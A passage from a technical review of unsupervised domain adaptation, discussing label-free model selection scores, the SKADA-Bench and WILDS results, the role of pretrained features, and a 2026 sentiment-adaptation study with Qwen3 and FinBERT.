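The baseline is the source-only model with the highest source accuracy, which scored 63.5%. Choosing the DANN model with target labels would have given a gain of 4.8 points over the baseline. Choosing it by source accuracy would have given a loss of 1.1 points, and choosing it by V-measure a gain of 1.1. Three quarters of the DANN models scored below the baseline, so picking settings at random would usually have lowered accuracy.

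V-measure had the best average rank of the 15 scores and closed about 70% of the gap between the baseline and the best MCC model. Ericsson and colleagues needed target labels to identify it as the best score, so it might do less well on new problems. Using it to choose among source-only models also gave very poor results. The best scores all worked better when computed on target data held out from adaptation, but this leaves less data for adaptation.

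Two newer settings were riskier. In one, source-free adaptation, the developer has a trained model and unlabelled target data but no source data. Ericsson and colleagues tested three algorithms on Office-Home, using 12 different scores to choose a model. In 17 of the 36 combinations, the chosen model was less accurate than the original, and some chosen models had accuracy below 2%. The original model was always among the candidates, so choosing it would have avoided these losses.

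Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to each batch of inputs as it arrives. On photographs with artificial fog, noise and similar damage, the algorithm TENT raised accuracy from 70.6% to about 84% with most of the label-free scores. But on Office-Home, no combination of algorithm and label-free score matched the original model's 57.0%. Adaptation may have worked much better on the damaged photographs because artificial damage leaves the objects and the class proportions unchanged.

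### Unlabelled data from real deployments

WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts come from real applications, such as a change of hospital or region. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled data without changing the labelled data or the measures of accuracy, so any gain over the earlier results comes from the unlabelled data or the method that uses them. The tests covered alignment methods (including DANN and CORAL), self-training on predicted labels, and further pretraining on the unlabelled inputs.

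Many of the methods did no better than ordinary supervised training. The only clear successes were on two image datasets, Camelyon17 (microscope images of tissue from several hospitals) and FMoW (satellite images). Camelyon17 is close to the case that alignment is designed for, because differences between scanners or staining methods change how an image looks but not what it shows. On text, continuing to pretrain a language model on unlabelled data did not help, although earlier research had found that it did.

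### SKADA-Bench

Most benchmarks test deep networks on images. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, instead tested 20 "shallow" methods, which adapt a fixed set of features and then train an ordinary classifier. The benchmark has four simulated shifts and eight real datasets of images, text, tables and brain recordings, which together give 51 real pairs of source and target. The methods fall into four groups:

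- Reweighting methods include kernel mean matching, KLIEP and weights from a domain classifier.
- Mapping methods, such as CORAL and optimal transport, move the source data so that they resemble the target data.
- Subspace methods look for a few directions in which the domains agree.
- The remaining methods include one that trains on its own predicted labels.

Lalou and colleagues chose the settings by nested validation, which works as follows.

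1. Set aside a random 20% of the source and target data for the final test.
2. Split the remaining 80% again, adapt on four fifths of it with each candidate setting, and compute a label-free score on the other fifth.
3. Repeat step 2 for five random splits and keep the setting with the best average score.
4. Retrain with that setting on the whole 80%, and measure accuracy on the data from step 1.
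5. Repeat everything for five different test sets.

The target labels are used only in step 4, with one exception. For each method, Lalou and colleagues chose the one of six label-free scores that gave the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets, and reported results with that score. A user without target labels could not make that choice, so the published results are still slightly optimistic.

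The classifier was whichever of logistic regression, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and boosted decision trees had the highest source accuracy. The table gives target accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift | 20 Newsgroups | Amazon reviews | Office-Home | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
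| Trained on target labels | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| KLIEP | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| CORAL | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Optimal transport, linear | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Optimal transport, smoothed | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

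The first three columns are two-dimensional simulations, where we know which assumption holds. Under covariate shift, the source-only model was within 0.04 of a model trained on target labels. No reweighting method scored above 0.89, and all six mapping methods scored between 0.71 and 0.78, because mapping moves labelled source points into regions where their labels are wrong. Mapping also hurts under label shift, for the same reason that aligning features hurts when class shares differ. The conditional shift was simulated by moving the data, and mapping raised accuracy from 0.66 to as much as 0.82, the same as training on target labels. Most reweighting methods had little effect there.

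So the same method can gain 16 points or lose 17, depending on the kind of shift. Smoothed optimal transport did both.

Lalou and colleagues attribute the tiny gains from reweighting to the classifier's flexibility. Their support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel can fit both source and target well, so weights have little to correct, as Byrd and Lipton had found for deep networks. When Lalou and colleagues repeated the test with a linear classifier, reweighting significantly outperformed the source-only model. This agrees with Shimodaira's theory and Hein's checkerboard experiment.

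### Real datasets and unknown shifts

On the eight real datasets, KLIEP's accuracy was always within 0.01 of the source-only model's. Lalou and colleagues suggest that support overlap fails on the image datasets, so the tuning often selected settings that made the weights nearly equal. If so, KLIEP was safe because it barely reweighted the data. They describe reweighting as generally robust to negative transfer, but kernel mean matching lowered accuracy on Amazon reviews from 0.70 to 0.57, and weights from two fitted Gaussians lowered accuracy on Office from 0.65 to 0.22.

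Mapping did well on handwritten digits and on the 20 Newsgroups data, which had only two classes. It gained almost nothing on Office and Office-Home, which have 31 and 65 classes. On Amazon reviews, four of the six mapping methods fell below the baseline, which Lalou and colleagues attribute to differences in class proportions. There was also little to gain on this dataset, because even a model trained on target labels scored only 0.73.

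Simple linear methods had the best average ranks on real data, with 4.1 for linear optimal transport and 5.1 for CORAL, against 10.7 for the source-only model. Lalou and colleagues recommend such methods as a safe default when the kind of shift is unknown. A linear map has few parameters, so it has fewer ways to match the wrong classes, much as Chuang and colleagues argued for encoders. But both methods lost about 15 points under simulated covariate shift, so the advice depends on which shifts are common in practice.

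Lalou and colleagues also ran several deep methods, but on a single test split because they take so much computation. On Office-Home, DANN scored 0.59, the source-only network 0.58 and MCC 0.66. On the brain recordings, which have only 288 examples per domain, DANN scored 0.41, below the baseline of 0.54. Linear optimal transport, which needs far less computation, scored 0.61 on the same recordings.

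### How well label-free scores track accuracy

A score is useful for choosing settings only if it rises and falls with target accuracy. Lalou and colleagues measured the correlation between each score and target accuracy across all methods, datasets and inner splits.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circular validation | Accuracy on the source after adapting to the target and back again with predicted labels | 0.71 |
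| Importance weighting | Accuracy on held-out source data, weighted towards the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Whether predictions stay consistent on blends of target inputs | 0.34 |
| Prediction entropy | How confident the model is on the target | 0.06 or less |
| SND | Whether each target input has many close neighbours | 0.06 or less |
| DEV | Weighted source loss, computed in feature space | 0.06 or less |

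Circular validation is the same idea as the reverse validation that Ganin and colleagues used for DANN. Circular validation was the best score for 10 of the 20 methods, and importance weighting was best for four. Both are only rough guides, since a score close to 1 occurred with target accuracies anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0. Kernel mean matching and two forms of optimal transport could lose up to 10% accuracy when a label-free score replaced target labels.

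Part of the correlation probably comes from differences between datasets. Source and target accuracy are both high on an easy dataset and both low on a hard one, so a score can correlate well overall and still choose badly among models for one task. Musgrave and colleagues found the reverse for DEV, which looked useless over all tasks together but had an average correlation of 0.40 when they computed it separately for each task. SND did badly in all three benchmarks.

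High confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because adaptation can make a model confident and wrong. Circular validation can also miss errors. If adaptation to the target swaps two classes, a second adaptation back to the source can reverse the swap and recover the correct source labels. The circular validation score could therefore be perfect in the interval example, where alignment gave every target input the wrong label.

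### Better pretrained features

Most image and text models now start from a network already trained on a very large dataset, and the choice of that network can matter more than the adaptation method. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, summarise several studies of this effect. In 2022, Kim and colleagues found that the best pretrained networks, without access to the target domain, outperformed the best adaptation methods. They also found that older adaptation methods beat the newest ones when given a modern pretrained network. No method was consistently best, and negative transfer still occurred.

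This comparison shows that researchers who pair a new method with a newer network, and compare it with an old baseline, can mistake the effect of the network for the effect of the method. It does not show that adaptation is useless, because a developer can combine adaptation with a newer network. Similarly, in Ganin and colleagues' earlier review experiments, better features raised accuracy far more than DANN did.

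Pretraining may help by doing the useful part of alignment in advance. A network trained on millions of varied pictures may place a drawing of a dog close to a photograph of a dog because the two shared a label or a context in its training data. Alignment without target labels has no such evidence about which classes belong together. Diniz and colleagues also cite work by Tang and Jia on adapting from synthetic to real images, in which no adaptation method beat the source-only model without pretraining. JCAR's results on Office-Home with randomly initialised ResNets were similar.

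Diniz and colleagues propose a way to choose the pretrained network and the source domain before adapting anything. They average the pretrained features of each source class to get one centre per class. For each target input, they compute the distance d₁ to the nearest centre and d₂ to the second nearest. The score is the average of

( d₂ − d₁ ) / d₂

over all target inputs. If an input is at distance 0.2 from the "dog" centre and 0.5 from the "cat" centre, it contributes 0.6. An input halfway between the two contributes 0.

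They report a strong correlation between this score and target accuracy after adaptation on four image benchmarks. The accuracies came mostly from published papers and an open-source library, so many of them may depend on settings chosen with target labels. The score also treats the nearest class as the correct one. If a scanner reads high and so places healthy patients next to the centre of the sick class, its data would still get an excellent score. Such errors may be rare with natural images and good networks, but the unlabelled data cannot rule them out.

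### A sentiment study from 2026

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, tested adaptation using pretrained language models with fixed parameters. They trained only a small network on the models' outputs to tell positive from negative texts. The source data were about 72,000 labelled product and restaurant reviews, and the targets were SST-2, a set of 872 sentences from film reviews, and 93 sentences of financial news.

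On the film reviews, adaptation made almost no difference. Without it, the four models had macro F1 scores (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) between 0.856 and 0.928. Adaptation raised a model's score by at most 0.003 and lowered it by as much as 0.028.

The differences were larger on the financial texts. The table compares two general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and FinBERT, a small model with extra pretraining on financial text. The contrastive loss pulls source examples of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart.

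| Added to the training loss | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.978 |
| DANN and maximum mean discrepancy | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.763 |

DANN lowered FinBERT's score from 0.902 to 0.796, while DANN combined with the maximum mean discrepancy raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score from 0.309 to 0.637. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to how much financial information each model already contains. FinBERT's features distinguish financial language from other language, which helps it judge financial news, and DANN trains the small network to remove this distinction. The smallest Qwen3 model contains little financial information that could be lost, so aligning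 the two domains helps.

The explanation is plausible and fits the theory, in which alignment discards information, but the evidence for it is thin. Each sentence is about 1% of the test set, so the 0.106 that FinBERT lost with DANN amounts to roughly ten sentences. Nearly all the runs used a single random seed. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which Tran and colleagues ran three times. Its scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.118 across seeds, which is larger than FinBERT's loss.

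The smallest model's baseline score of 0.309 also suggests that, before adaptation, it gave nearly all the financial sentences the same label. About 61% of the sentences are positive, so labelling every sentence negative would score 0.28 and labelling every one positive would score 0.38. Some of the model's gain may therefore come from moving a badly placed threshold, which is much simpler than aligning two distributions.

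Training order mattered more than the adaptation loss. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.421 on average when Tran and colleagues trained it directly for the financial texts, and 0.944 when they first adapted it to the film reviews with all three losses. They also adapted each model on the same 93 sentences they later tested it on, without using the labels, so the scores do not measure performance on new financial text.

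Tran and colleagues tentatively suggest matching distributions when the pretrained model has not learned about the target domain, and using a contrastive loss when it has. A developer therefore has to know which case applies. FinBERT's training history is a strong hint, but for a general-purpose model the obvious test is its accuracy on labelled target examples.
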